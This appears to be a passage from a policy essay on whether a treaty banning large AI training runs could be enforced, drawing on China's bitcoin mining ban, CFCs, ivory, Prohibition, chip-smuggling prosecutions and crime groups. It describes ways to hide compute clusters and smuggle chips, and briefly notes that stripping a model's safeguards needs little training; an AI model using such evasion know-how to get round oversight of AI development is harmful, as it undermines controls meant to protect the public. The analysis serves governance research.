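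Officials tried to make mining expensive and unreliable, but the notice did not make it a crime. It added 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour to the power price for mines that were winding down. Inner Mongolia charged an extra 1 yuan and Sichuan an extra 2, in places where businesses normally paid 0.6 to 0.8. In 2022 Shanghai's economy and informatization commission told the city's data center operators to check their own sites for miners and sign a pledge not to take part in mining. Operators who broke the pledge faced higher power prices and penalties under the public credit system.

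Chinese courts also stopped enforcing mining contracts. When two companies brought a contract dispute to a Beijing court, it declared the contract void, dismissed all the claims and alerted the authorities in Sichuan, who had the mines demolished. A miner cheated by a landlord or supplier could therefore lose the whole business by complaining. The owner of an illegal AI cluster would face the same risk.

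But buying the machines stayed legal. In November 2025 the machine maker Canaan said that China still permitted their manufacture and sale, according to a Reuters report carried by GulfBase (2025). In February 2026 eight Chinese authorities issued a new notice on virtual currencies. Liao, Xia and colleagues at the law firm Han Kun read it as largely a continuation of the old rules, but ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that it also bars manufacturers from selling mining machines inside China. So for its first four and a half years, the mining ban was the reverse of an American export control, because it outlawed using hardware that anyone in the country could buy.

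The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance tracked what happened next using location data from four mining pools, which combine many miners' machines and share out the income. *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) gives figures up to the ban, covering about 37% of the world's mining capacity. The Centre's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) continues the series to January 2022. For 2025 and 2026, the best figures come from the mining-services company Luxor, in Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) and later editions. Luxor's figures may not be strictly comparable with the Centre's.

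| Date | China's share of world bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021, just before the ban | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | about zero |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% |
| Early 2026 | 11.7% |
| Mid-2026 | 12.2% |

Neither the fall to zero nor the jump to 22% should be taken at face value. Most Chinese miners probably did switch off at first. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reported that the world's mining capacity fell by 38% in June 2021, roughly what China had been contributing. But a miner can hide its location by sending its internet traffic through another country. In August the data put 9% of the world's mining in Ireland and Germany, where the researchers knew of no significant mines. Cambridge thinks that nobody could have built enough hidden sites in a month to explain the jump, and that many Chinese miners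 instead kept working behind foreign connections that summer and felt safe enough to use Chinese ones by September.

If all the supposed Irish and German machines were really in China, they would account for about 11 EH/s, or just over a third of the 30 EH/s that reappeared in September. The rest of the machines had either had their location hidden by connections elsewhere or been switched off and restarted.

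The same data roughly show how much mining the ban removed. Cambridge's figures imply a world total of about 149 EH/s in January 2021. If the total was similar in April, China had about 69 EH/s just before the ban. In January 2022 it had about 40 EH/s, nearly 60% as much. Some of that loss might have happened without a ban, because China's share had already fallen from 75.5% to 46% in the 19 months to April 2021, though that fall could just mean that mining grew faster elsewhere.

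### Where the machines went

Many Chinese miners moved or sold their machines. An American mining executive told The Information that some were selling them second-hand and others were shipping their equipment to places like Kazakhstan. Fortune (2021) quoted the company BIT Mining as saying that some of these machines may already have been running again overseas by September 2021. American mining capacity rose by 63% between June and August, from 26 to 43 EH/s. By the end of the year the world total had almost fully recovered, even though the ban had cut mining in China substantially.

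Second-hand mining machines became cheaper that summer, as one would expect when thousands of owners had to sell before a deadline. But bitcoin also lost about half its value between April and July, which made the machines worth less everywhere. The fall in machine prices is therefore weak evidence that the ban reduced demand for them.

The bitcoin network issues new coins at a roughly fixed rate, so when the shutdown removed 38% of capacity, each machine still running could expect to earn about 61% more bitcoin once the network had adjusted. This advantage lasted only about six months, because machines restarted in other countries and competed for the same coins. A hidden AI laboratory could benefit from a similar scarcity if other developers stopped training, and its advantage could last much longer if the main AI powers all enforced a ban.

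Some of the departing miners soon had trouble in their new countries. Kazakhstan's share of world mining rose from 8.2% in April 2021 to 18.1% in August. Then the country ran short of electricity, and the government raised taxes on miners and began to pursue unregistered ones. By mid-2026 Kazakhstan had dropped out of the top ten mining countries.

### Mining's return

*Bitcoin’s Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (TheEnergyMag, October 2025) described it as common knowledge in the industry that Bitcoin mining had never entirely left China. Sources in the machine trade pointed to Xinjiang, a region in the far west with more electricity than it can use or export. A private miner who started there in late 2024 told Reuters that people mine where electricity is cheap and that new projects were under construction. Canaan, which makes mining machines, got 30.3% of its revenue from China in 2024,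 up from 2.8% in 2022.

Reuters's sources gave two reasons for the revival. Bitcoin had reached record prices, and some cash-strapped local governments had built too many data centers and had spare power and computing capacity. Together, these reasons suggest that the ban became weaker as mining became more profitable and local officials had less reason to stop it, not that a ban on use has no effect.

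The authorities tried again in Xinjiang in December 2025. Burleson (2025), in *Bitcoin Mining Network Rebounds After Scare in Xinjiang, China*, relayed reports that 400,000 machines had shut down and a claim from a former Canaan executive that the network had lost about 100 EH/s in a day. Luxor's figures, given by Philpot (2026) in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, show a much smaller loss, with Chinese capacity falling from 145 EH/s in the last quarter of 2025 to 125 EH/s in the first quarter of 2026. Either most of the machines soon restarted or the first reports were exaggerated.

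By mid-2026 Chinese mining capacity had fallen further, to 115 EH/s. Philpot attributes this partly to continued enforcement in Xinjiang, but bitcoin had also lost half its value since October 2025, and miners everywhere were switching off their older machines. Since late 2025 American capacity had fallen by 11% and Chinese capacity by 21%. If Chinese miners would have cut back as much as American ones without enforcement, then enforcement accounts for about half of the Chinese decline.

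### Why mining is easier to hide than training

A mine earns money every day it runs, whereas a training run usually pays only if it finishes. At the 3% monthly risk of discovery used earlier, a two-year training run has a 48% chance of finishing, but a miner who loses everything when caught would still collect on average about 70% of two years' income. At a monthly risk of 10%, the figures fall to 8% for the training run and 35% for the miner.

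A miner's machines don't have to work together, so the miner can also spread them over a hundred sheds and lose only one shed in a raid. Cambridge lists small, scattered sites and off-grid electricity among the main ways Chinese miners hid. The owner of a training cluster could limit the loss from a raid by saving copies of the unfinished model and resuming training elsewhere, but would need a second large cluster.

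Bitcoin is also unusually easy to sell. A coin from an illegal mine sells for the same price as any other, so m, the share of a machine's value that an illegal user can get, stays close to one. The penalty F was low for most miners, because mining itself was not a crime. The loss of customers and the threat of prison would deter most companies from training in secret, but miners faced neither. The return of mining is good evidence that people can run large amounts of illegal computing for years, but probably fewer would hide a training cluster than mining suggests.

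In one respect, miners were easier to deter than illegal AI trainers would be, because electricity is their main running cost. Sichuan's surcharge of 2 yuan per kilowatt-hour could ruin them. It would add more than 50,000 yuan a year to the cost of running a typical 3-kilowatt machine, and in one court case a buyer had paid 62,000 yuan for three machines, or about 21,000 yuan each. An H100 uses about 1.6 kilowatts including cooling, so the same surcharge would cost its owner roughly $3,900 a year, while the chip itself cost $31,000 in 2025. Raising electricity bills would therefore deter very few owners, and a government that wanted to stop illegal training would have to use the bills to find them.

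### Refrigerant for old cars

Rich countries agreed to phase out CFCs under the 1987 Montreal Protocol. The United States banned almost all new production and imports from the start of 1996, but people could keep using the equipment they had, and mechanics could refill it with recycled gas or gas from old stocks. Tens of millions of American cars had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12. The law restricted the supply of CFCs but not their use, much as export controls do with chips.

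The refrigerant CFC-12 cost roughly a dollar a pound at the end of the 1980s and between $10 and $20 by the mid-1990s. Part of the increase came from a federal tax, which reached $5.35 a pound in 1995 and let smugglers undercut lawful dealers even before the ban on CFCs began. Estimates from the time put smuggling into the United States at around 10,000 tonnes a year. Much of it came from Russia, which was late to close its CFC factories, and some smugglers passed off new gas as recycled.

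Drivers paid the higher price for CFC-12 because it was a small part of the cost of owning a car. A refill might take three pounds, which cost $45 at $15 a pound, while converting the air conditioner to another refrigerant could cost several hundred dollars. If the conversion cost $300, a driver who needed one refill would save money by converting only if CFC-12 cost more than $100 a pound. A company that has already built a data center and hired engineers has a similar reason to pay a high price for the chips it still needs.

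Even so, smugglers were supplying only around 3% of the amount of CFCs that Americans had used in 1986, when the trade was lawful and use was about 300,000 tonnes. This was mostly because manufacturers had switched to other chemicals. By the mid-1990s new cars used a different refrigerant, and demand for CFC-12 shrank as old cars were scrapped. Nobody can separate the ban's effect from that of the substitutes, since the ban was also the reason manufacturers developed them. Under a ban on AI training, companies that want to run chatbots would have a comparable substitute in lawful inference chips, but people who want to train a large model would have none.

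CFCs later provided a test of a ban on use as well. By 2010 China had prohibited nearly all production and use of CFCs, including CFC-11, which factories had used to make insulating foam. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka et al., 2018) found from air samples that emissions had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, where some foam makers had gone back to CFC-11 because it was cheaper. The Chinese authorities then stepped up inspections, and emissions fell sharply by 2019. The ban on use had little effect in those factories while the owners saw no risk of getting caught, but it seems to have worked quickly once they did. Scientists could detect the violations from hundreds of kilometres away because CFC-11 stays in the air for decades, whereas a hidden training run leaves no such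 trace.

### Ivory as a raw material

Until 2017 China had a lawful ivory trade, with more than 170 licensed carving factories and shops. It pledged in September 2015 to end almost all of this trade, published a timetable in December 2016, and had closed every licensed business by the end of 2017. The ban barred carvers from using ivory and collectors from buying more, but people could still keep the pieces they had bought lawfully, give them away or leave them to their children.

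Lucy Vigne and Esmond Martin, who surveyed ivory markets for the conservation group Save the Elephants, asked Chinese traders what they paid for raw tusks. The average wholesale price was $2,100 a kilogram in early 2014. It fell to $1,100 by late 2015 and to $730 by early 2017, a drop of 65% in three years. The buyers were mainly carvers and their suppliers, and a carver who expects to lose the right to sell will pay less for material. The price of training chips similarly depends on what buyers expect to earn from the finished product.

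But nearly three quarters of the fall in price had happened by late 2015, more than a year before the government published its timetable for the ban. Carvers may have seen the ban coming, but China's economy was also slowing, and a campaign against corruption had made officials wary of accepting expensive gifts. Traders with large stocks had good reason to sell before the deadline, which would have pushed the price down even if demand had not changed. The surveys also ended before the ban took full effect, so their prices reflect what traders expected it to do.

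In consumer surveys for the conservation groups WWF and TRAFFIC, the share of respondents in Chinese cities who said they had bought ivory in the past year fell from 31% in 2017 to 14% in 2018. Some of that fall may reflect reluctance to admit a crime. Some of the trade had also moved across the border to Laos. Vigne and Martin found that ivory shops there were multiplying before the Chinese ban took effect, and that most of their customers came from mainland China.

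The lawful trade had helped smugglers in one way. Each licensed carving came with an identity card, and dishonest dealers reused the cards to sell carvings from poached tusks. Once the shops closed, the cards no longer provided cover. The MIRI draft, however, would keep a large licensed trade in chips for inference, so a dishonest dealer could try to pass off smuggled chips as registered ones. Chips are harder to disguise than carvings because inspectors can check their serial numbers against the factory's records. Still, a lawful trade that draws customers away from smugglers might also make the remaining smugglers harder to spot.

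### Alcohol Prohibition

From January 1920, American law banned making, transporting and selling alcoholic drinks. Drinking them remained legal, as did serving guests at home with alcohol bought before the ban. In 1930 the Supreme Court confirmed that buying alcohol as an ordinary customer was not an offence under the federal law.

Bootleggers paid no tax on their sales, so there are no direct records of how much people drank during Prohibition. *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) estimates consumption from deaths from alcoholism and cirrhosis of the liver, arrests for drunkenness, and admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis. It uses years when sales were legal to measure how these figures moved with drinking, then applies that relationship to the 1920s. The paper estimates that consumption first fell to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose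 to 60–70% over the next several years. When Prohibition ended in 1933, consumption hardly changed at first and took about another decade to recover fully.

Alcohol also became much more expensive, though the increase varied greatly from drink to drink. If prices tripled on average and consumption settled at 65% of its old level, the price elasticity of demand was about 0.4, assuming nothing else changed. Sellers' revenue would then have almost doubled, with most of it going to bootleggers. Miron and Zwiebel concluded that the law had little effect on drinking beyond its effect on the price, as one would expect when drinkers themselves face no penalty.

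The initial fall is hard to attribute to Prohibition alone. More than half the states had already banned alcohol, and the federal government had restricted brewing and distilling during the First World War. Cirrhosis also takes years to develop, so deaths in 1921 partly reflect drinking from many years earlier. Dills and Miron (2004) compared states that went dry at different times and found that Prohibition reduced cirrhosis deaths by only 10% to 20%.

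The ban also changed what people drank. Warburton estimated in *The Economic Results of Prohibition* (1932) that Americans drank about 70% less beer in the late 1920s than before the First World War, but about 10% more spirits. A truckload of whisky carries much more alcohol than a truckload of beer and is no easier for the police to spot. Chip smugglers have a similar reason to prefer the most powerful chips, and Epoch AI's figures show that they shifted toward more powerful chips between 2024 and 2025. Tighter chip controls could therefore reduce the number of smuggled chips by more than they reduce their total computing power.

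### How far the comparison with chips holds

Prices moved in the expected direction in all four cases. They rose for alcohol and CFCs, where the law punished suppliers, and fell for raw ivory and second-hand mining machines, whose buyers were losing the right to use them. Each change has at least one other plausible cause, so this is modest support for the theory.

The quantities give less reason to expect that outlawing use will keep demand down permanently. Chinese mining and American drinking both collapsed at first and then recovered to around 60% of their earlier levels, even though only one of the laws punished users. Mining took months to recover and drinking took several years. China's share of world mining later fell to about a quarter of its level just before the ban, but much of that fall reflects growth elsewhere.

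A government enforcing a training ban would have far fewer people to watch than officials did under Prohibition, when tens of millions of Americans drank and each needed only a small amount of alcohol. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. If owners kept them all in clusters of 5,000, police would have about 130 sites to find. If owners split them into lots of 16, there would be more than 41,000 sites, which a police force the size of China's could still manage. Prohibition is therefore probably too pessimistic a guide to how well a government could enforce a training ban, as is the ban on CFC-12, a refrigerant that tens of millions of drivers used in their car air conditioners.

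Small goods are also easier to hide. Police can miss a tusk in a suitcase or a can of refrigerant in a car boot even when they try hard, but they could hardly have missed the mines. If there really were 400,000 machines in Xinjiang and each used 3 kilowatts, together they drew 1.2 gigawatts, which is as much as a large nuclear reactor produces or about 150 clusters of 5,000 H100s use. Some of that power came from outside the public grid, but somebody still had to generate and sell it. Local officials more likely tolerated the mines than failed to find them, so the mining case is weak evidence of how well an AI cluster could hide from a government that was really looking for it.

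In all four cases, some country nearby had looser rules. Miners went to Kazakhstan and the United States, ivory buyers went to Laos, and bootleggers brought whisky from Canada. A treaty that included both the United States and China would leave fewer places to go. Chips also come from a handful of factories, whereas anyone can make wine at home. CFCs are the best comparison for the part of a treaty that covers factories, because smugglers lost their main source when Russia closed its last CFC factories in 2000. But Chinese factories might keep making chips outside a treaty, and the hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips already in China would work for years after the last delivery.

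Finally, the authorities did not always want to enforce these bans. New York repealed its Prohibition law in 1923 and left most enforcement to a small number of federal agents. *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* (Ouyang, 2021) reported that China's planning agency announced in late 2021 that it would concentrate on industrial-scale mining and state-owned organizations, which left smaller private miners with less to fear. Venezuela's government reaffirmed a complete ban on mining in May 2026, but mining capacity there still rose by about 20% between March and June, probably because the state runs most of the country's mines.

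A government that believed an illegal training run could kill everyone would have a much stronger motive to enforce a ban than Beijing had to stop bitcoin mining. Its provincial officials might not share that belief, though, and some would still have surplus electricity to sell. Under the MIRI draft, foreign inspectors would watch the registered data centers, but the search for small unregistered ones would fall mainly to the same local authorities that let the bitcoin mines come back.

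## Organized crime as seller and as user

Prohibition made some American gangs rich, and the cocaine trade later did the same for Latin American cartels. But the people named in court records on chip smuggling have so far mostly been executives, brokers and owners of small technology companies. A training ban could bring in crime groups as sellers, if it made smuggling more profitable and more dangerous, or as users, if they wanted a powerful model for themselves.

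### Who smuggles chips now

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people over about $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a co-founder of Supermicro and the general manager of its Taiwan office told a company in Southeast Asia which servers to order. That company allegedly claimed to be the final user, then had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China, where outside brokers had customers.

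The group allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to deceive Supermicro's own compliance staff during an audit in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the US Commerce Department, surveillance cameras filmed two brokers using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers, which they then stuck on the dummies. Inspectors under the MIRI draft would therefore have to open the machines or switch them on rather than rely on serial-number stickers.

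One of the brokers, whom prosecutors call a "fixer", pleaded guilty in October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the Taiwan manager is a fugitive. In December prosecutors added the head of a Chinese electronics company, who allegedly paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated their shipment to China (The Straits Times, *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology*, 2026). Megaspeed, which prosecutors have not charged, says its business is lawful.

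The new charges suggest that the two largest cases in Epoch AI's count belong to overlapping networks. The ten other cases total only about 30,000 H100-equivalents and range from a student with six chips to a company with about 10,000. Chips went through middlemen in every diversion case Epoch AI knew of.

More recent arrests follow the same pattern. In October 2026, American agents arrested the owner of a Californian technology company for allegedly sending servers worth more than $300 million to China in 2023 and 2024 (CNA, *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million*, 2026). Taiwanese authorities arrested three people and seized about 50 servers bound for China through Japan (Asia Times, 2026). In an earlier investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, the US Department of Justice seized over $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash, and a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty.

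Businesspeople dominate the trade, probably because a smuggler placing a large server order needs a company that the manufacturer will accept as a customer and plausible paperwork about where the servers are going. People who already work in the industry have both.

One established crime group may also have taken part. The *Financial Times* linked the network around Megaspeed to Hu Xiaowei, whom American authorities accuse of helping to smuggle Nvidia chips. In *Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans*, the US Treasury describes Hu as second-in-command of the Prince Group, a Cambodian organization it has sanctioned for running online scams. Faisal (2026), in *FT Ties Alice Huang to $7.5 Billion Nvidia Chip Smuggling Network*, reports that the newspaper described companies that could buy from Nvidia, offshore firms that could pass Nvidia's checks, and an underground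 route for the hardware and the money.

The evidence for this link is weak. The Prince Group denies that Hu ever worked for it. The Treasury's June 2026 statement accuses Hu of managing companies and running illegal gambling but does not mention chips. *Japan Arrests Alleged Associate of Cambodia's Sanctioned Prince Group* (Young and Davies, 2026) reported that Japanese police arrested Hu that month over falsified records. If the link is real, the group probably contributed by moving money and goods, since other companies in the network already had access to Nvidia.

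American officials also allege that this network diverted about 240,000 chips, nearly five times as many as Epoch AI counted as missing from Megaspeed. That would be about half of all the chips that Epoch thinks smugglers brought into China in 2024 and 2025. If the officials are right, the trade is much more concentrated than the crowds of small dealers in Shenzhen suggest, and police could do more damage to it by breaking up a single network.

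### What crime groups could offer as sellers

Harsher penalties would favour sellers who are less afraid of them. The break-even formula from the economics of illegal goods can illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose an executive at a server company can get a server and evade the authorities for $600,000, while a crime group has to spend $900,000 because it must first bribe someone like that executive. Each has a 20% chance of getting caught, but punishment would be twice as bad for the executive, who has a career and a reputation to lose.

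| | Executive | Crime group |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of server and evasion | $600,000 | $900,000 |
| Penalty per server, in money terms | $1 million | $500,000 |
| Break-even price | $1 million | $1.25 million |
| Break-even price if penalties are five times higher | $2 million | $1.75 million |

With the original penalties, the executive can undercut the crime group. Their break-even prices are equal when penalties triple, and if penalties rise further, the crime group can sell for less. If the crime group could also bribe customs officers and cut its risk to 10%, its break-even price with the highest penalties would fall to about $1.3 million.

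American penalties may not rise much, since conspiring to violate the export controls already carries up to 20 years in prison. A treaty would raise penalties more in other countries. Dealers in China can currently resell smuggled chips legally, and middlemen in some other countries face milder charges than they would in the United States. If all these countries imposed heavy sentences, many shopkeepers and part-time traders would probably quit the trade, and the remaining sellers would face less competition.

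But a crime group would find few customers. Someone who bought 1,600 H100s for a secret training run might never return except for spare parts, whereas a cocaine dealer can expect the same customers every week. At the repair rates reported in China, the chip buyer would have to fix or replace 320 to 800 of those chips each year. This repair trade would be a useful sideline for a smuggler but a small business for a large criminal organization. Even if higher prices raised smugglers' total revenue, it might come from a handful of deals that nobody could count on repeating.

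A market with few buyers is also easy for the police to infiltrate. Suppose a smuggler expects to make $20 million from an order, but would lose the equivalent of $80 million if the buyer turned out to be a police officer. The deal is worth the risk only if fewer than one in five buyers are police. To reach that ratio, the police would need ten undercover officers if there were 40 genuine buyers, and 10,000 if there were 40,000.

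Crime groups have ways around both problems. They can deal only with customers introduced by someone they trust, and chips don't have to be their only source of income. A group that already launders money or smuggles drugs across a border could add an occasional load of servers at little extra cost. The most likely arrangement is probably a partnership in which an insider gets the chips and a crime group moves them.

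### Nuclear smuggling as a market with few buyers

Nuclear smugglers have long had trouble finding customers. From 1993 to the end of 2023, governments reported 4,243 incidents involving lost, stolen or trafficked radioactive material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Only 350 had a confirmed or likely link to trafficking or malicious use, and for another 1,045 there was too little information to tell. Around 20 of the 350 involved highly enriched uranium or plutonium, the materials used to make nuclear bombs.

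In several of the best-known cases, the buyer was an undercover officer. In 1994 German agents posed as buyers, and police arrested the smugglers who flew about 360 grams of plutonium from Moscow to Munich. Critics in Germany accused the agents of creating the demand themselves. Georgian officers also posed as customers to catch a Russian trader with about 80 grams of highly enriched uranium in 2006 and two Armenians with a smaller amount in 2010. Some thieves had no buyer in mind. In 1992 an engineer at a Russian nuclear institute stole about 1.5 kilograms of enriched uranium, a little at a time, and the police caught him by chance before he found a buyer.

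These cases make genuine buyers look rarer than they are, because a smuggler who found one might never appear in the records. A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked with engineers and businesspeople from several countries to run the most successful nuclear black market that investigators have exposed. It sold equipment and designs for enriching uranium to the governments of Iran, Libya and North Korea. The network was much more like the alleged Supermicro scheme than like a drug cartel.

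Buyers in both trades have trouble getting enough material. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly what a first bomb might need, about 300 times what the trader in Georgia had. An illegal developer who wanted 1,600 H100s and could find only people selling single eight-chip servers would need 200 deals. If 2% of the sellers were police officers, the developer would have less than a 2% chance of avoiding them all. A serious buyer would therefore look for one large supplier, which gives a well-organized group or a senior insider an advantage over small traders.

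Smugglers would find chips easier to sell than uranium. Stolen uranium has almost no buyers, but unregistered chips could be sold to people who wanted to run existing models in private. Hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips are also already in use, and their owners know who the dealers are. Undercover buyers would probably deter newcomers more than they would disrupt these existing relationships.

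### Could a drug cartel build superintelligence?

On the internet forum LessWrong, a commenter asked MIRI's Technical Governance Team how a training ban would stop a Latin American drug cartel from building superintelligence. The commenter said that cartels are rich, interested in unusual technology and hard to defeat for good, that a ban would leave many chips idle, and that a "surprisingly high number" of AI researchers might be willing to work for a cartel. If everyone else had stopped, the commenter argued, the first group to succeed could gain a decisive advantage. Governments could hardly invite the cartels to join a treaty, since that would mean recognizing them as something like states.

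Aaron Scher of MIRI called the cartels a good case study and agreed that the general problem was not trivial. But he didn't expect many idle chips, because lawful inference would sustain a strong legal market. He compared the problem to keeping weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. Treaty members would crack down on smuggling, and few people know how to build frontier AI. Some of those experts might defect, but Scher thought that social pressure and government efforts against recruitment would stop most of them.

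Scher's point about a legal market weakens the commenter's argument, but the chips would still exist. Elsewhere in the discussion, MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. Even 10,000 would be enough for six clusters of 1,600 H100s, each able to reach 10^26 FLOP in two years. The number of unmonitored chips should fall over time as they break, but a cartel could act before many of them do.

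Money isn't much of an obstacle to a single run either. The US Treasury cites a government estimate that Americans lost at least $10 billion to scam operations in Southeast Asia in 2024. Buying 1,600 smuggled H100s might cost about $100 million, or 1% of that. However, Anthropic spent nearly a hundred times the cost of those chips on computing in a single recent quarter. A cartel that wanted superintelligence would probably have to make discoveries that the best laboratories had not made with far more hardware, so the dispute is mainly about expertise.

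MIRI's gut estimate is that if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI, better algorithms might arrive at about a third of the current rate. A government could plausibly keep track of 500 people, but the thousands of others could still make that third of the progress, and a cartel might need only a few dozen of them. MIRI also cites early research finding that about two thirds of recent algorithmic advances needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide, so a cartel's researchers could do much of their work on a cluster that nobody has to register.

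Crime groups might also try to force people to work for them. The Treasury describes how scam gangs in Southeast Asia advertise fake technology jobs, confiscate recruits' passports, and make them defraud strangers under threat of violence. Some have a daily quota of targets. Force works fairly well in a scam centre because a boss can easily count messages and money. AI research often fails even when researchers do their best, so a cartel boss would struggle to tell whether a captive researcher was unlucky, incompetent or sabotaging the project. A cartel would do better to pay volunteers, though they could take its money and then inform on it.

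A cartel would have less trouble finding somewhere to put the chips. A cluster of 1,600 H100s uses about 2.6 megawatts with cooling. If the site had no power line, diesel generators could supply this by burning around 17,000 litres a day, roughly a tanker lorry every two days. The fuel would cost little compared with the chips. A guarded compound with thousands of workers might already use so much electricity that the cluster would not stand out. Local police may be afraid to enter such a place, or accept bribes to stay away. Other governments that learned of the project might be more willing to attack it than a state's data center, because the risk of war would be much lower.

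Most crime bosses would also have little reason to try. They would have to invest for years in a project that might produce nothing and could attract the attention of every major military power. If they shared MIRI's view of superintelligence, they would expect it to kill them too. A group with other motives might be more dangerous. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese doomsday cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, recruited scientists and spent heavily on its own weapons programme. It made a nerve agent whose chemistry had been known for decades, but failed to make effective biological weapons. A cult like that would find it much easier to repeat a published training method than to invent the missing steps towards superintelligence.

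Scher's answer is therefore fairly convincing at the start of a ban, when an amateur group would be years behind. It would weaken if better algorithms kept appearing or if AI could replace most of the missing experts, because the cartel would then need only the chips.

### What criminals use AI for today

Criminals already use AI heavily without training their own frontier models. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks that use AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial models. The attacks were faster and cheaper but of familiar kinds, and the agency thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

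A training ban would do little to stop these attacks, since the open models would still exist. It also wouldn't give the attackers much reason to buy smuggled chips. Some attackers want to remove a model's safeguards, but that takes very little training. By the usual rule of thumb, training a 70-billion-parameter model on a million tokens of examples takes about 4 × 10^17 FLOP, less than a twenty-thousandth of what the MIRI draft allows without permission.

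Criminals would want a secretly trained model if it was much better at hacking or fraud than anything they could download. Stealing one or buying access from its maker would usually be cheaper than running a cluster to train their own, and would require no research staff. A ban might therefore create a black market in models as well as chips. A model is much easier to smuggle than a server because the buyer needs only a copy.

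### Licensed medicines and banned cocaine

Opponents of chip regulation often compare it to the war on drugs. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, instead compares it to the American rules for medicines that can be addictive, such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can check. Patients put up with missed prescriptions and occasional shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax costs only about $14. Alexander expects chip rules to be easier to enforce because chip factories are fewer and belong to larger companies.

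Alexander was defending Plan A, which would license training as well as chips, so almost every customer would have a lawful way to get what they wanted, as a patient with a prescription does. The MIRI draft treats chips roughly as American law treats Adderall, but it treats large training runs like recreational cocaine, which nobody can get a licence for.

A licensed supply is not enough by itself to shrink an illegal market. American doctors can lawfully use cocaine as an anaesthetic in nasal surgery, but this does nothing to reduce the illegal trade, because people who buy from dealers want it for something else. Lawful inference chips are likewise of little use to buyers who want to do prohibited training. The larger the share of smuggled chips that such buyers want, the more the chip trade resembles the market for cocaine rather than Adderall, though with far fewer customers.

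Licensed medicines also reach people they weren't prescribed for. Around four million Americans misuse prescription stimulants each year, and most get them from friends or relatives rather than from a cartel. The equivalent for chips would be a registered data center whose owner secretly lets somebody else train on it. Inspectors could catch much of this by checking how the chips are used, whereas a pharmacist cannot check how a pill is used after dispensing it.

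People who have come to depend on a licensed trade can also turn to the illegal one if the rules tighten. In 2010 the maker of OxyContin, a prescription opioid, made its pills harder to crush and abuse. Many users switched to heroin, and American deaths from heroin overdoses more than doubled within three years. Companies are not addicted to AI, but many will have built their business around models they can run lawfully. If a treaty first allowed inference and then restricted it sharply, some of them would probably turn to smugglers. Crime groups would then gain steady customers, which secret training alone is unlikely to provide.

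## States as buyers and protectors

A crime group that trains a model in secret has to bribe or avoid the police, but a government can order the police to guard the building. A government can also supply electricity from a state utility, bind engineers with secrecy laws and pay them from a military budget. Like the hypothetical state buyer in the earlier example, it doesn't need customers, so secrecy would be much less of a disadvantage for it than for a firm.

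A technical lead is also worth more when everyone else has stopped training AI. Epoch AI puts the 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China at about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a total of roughly 22 million at the end of 2025. A state with 10,000 of them would have owned less than 0.05% of that total and could not have kept up with the leading companies. If a ban stopped those companies, the same 10,000 chips might be the largest cluster still training general models.

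### Inside and outside the treaty

If a country stays out of the treaty, its companies can run smuggled chips as openly as Chinese companies do now, and most of the demand a ban is meant to remove would survive there. If demand were proportional to GDP, a country with a tenth of China's GDP might buy 66,000 H100-equivalents, and a single cluster of that size could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 18 days. That estimate is probably too high, because few countries have as many AI developers for their size as China, though some developers might move. The MIRI Technical Governance Team worries that even a few relocated experts could greatly strengthen a project in a country outside the treaty, and that treaty members might secretly send their own research there.

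Smugglers would find it harder to supply a country outside the treaty than to supply China today. They now buy chips in places where anyone can own them, but under the treaty every large buyer in a member state would have to account for its chips. The MIRI team also proposes that members ban imports of AI services from non-party states. A company limited to a small home market would be willing to pay less for chips, even if its own government left it alone.

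In a member state that cheats, private companies would still have to fear the police, so the extra demand would come from the government's own project. That project would have to hide from foreign spies and inspectors. But domestic authorities control many of the tools for finding hidden clusters, such as electricity records and sting operations, and a cheating government could tell them to ignore its site. It could also prosecute private owners to look diligent. A government cluster should therefore be less likely to get caught than a private one of the same size.

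A state that had not joined the agreement might run its AI chip cluster openly. Deterring it would then depend on what other countries were willing to do about it.

### A. Q. Khan's customers

The Khan network was a black market in nuclear technology whose customers were governments. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) traces it to 1975, when Khan left a Dutch engineering firm with copied blueprints for uranium-enrichment centrifuges and contacts at nearly 100 suppliers. He used them to build an enrichment plant for Pakistan. In the mid-1980s he reportedly began ordering twice as many parts as Pakistan needed, and Western intelligence services apparently missed his shift from buying to selling.

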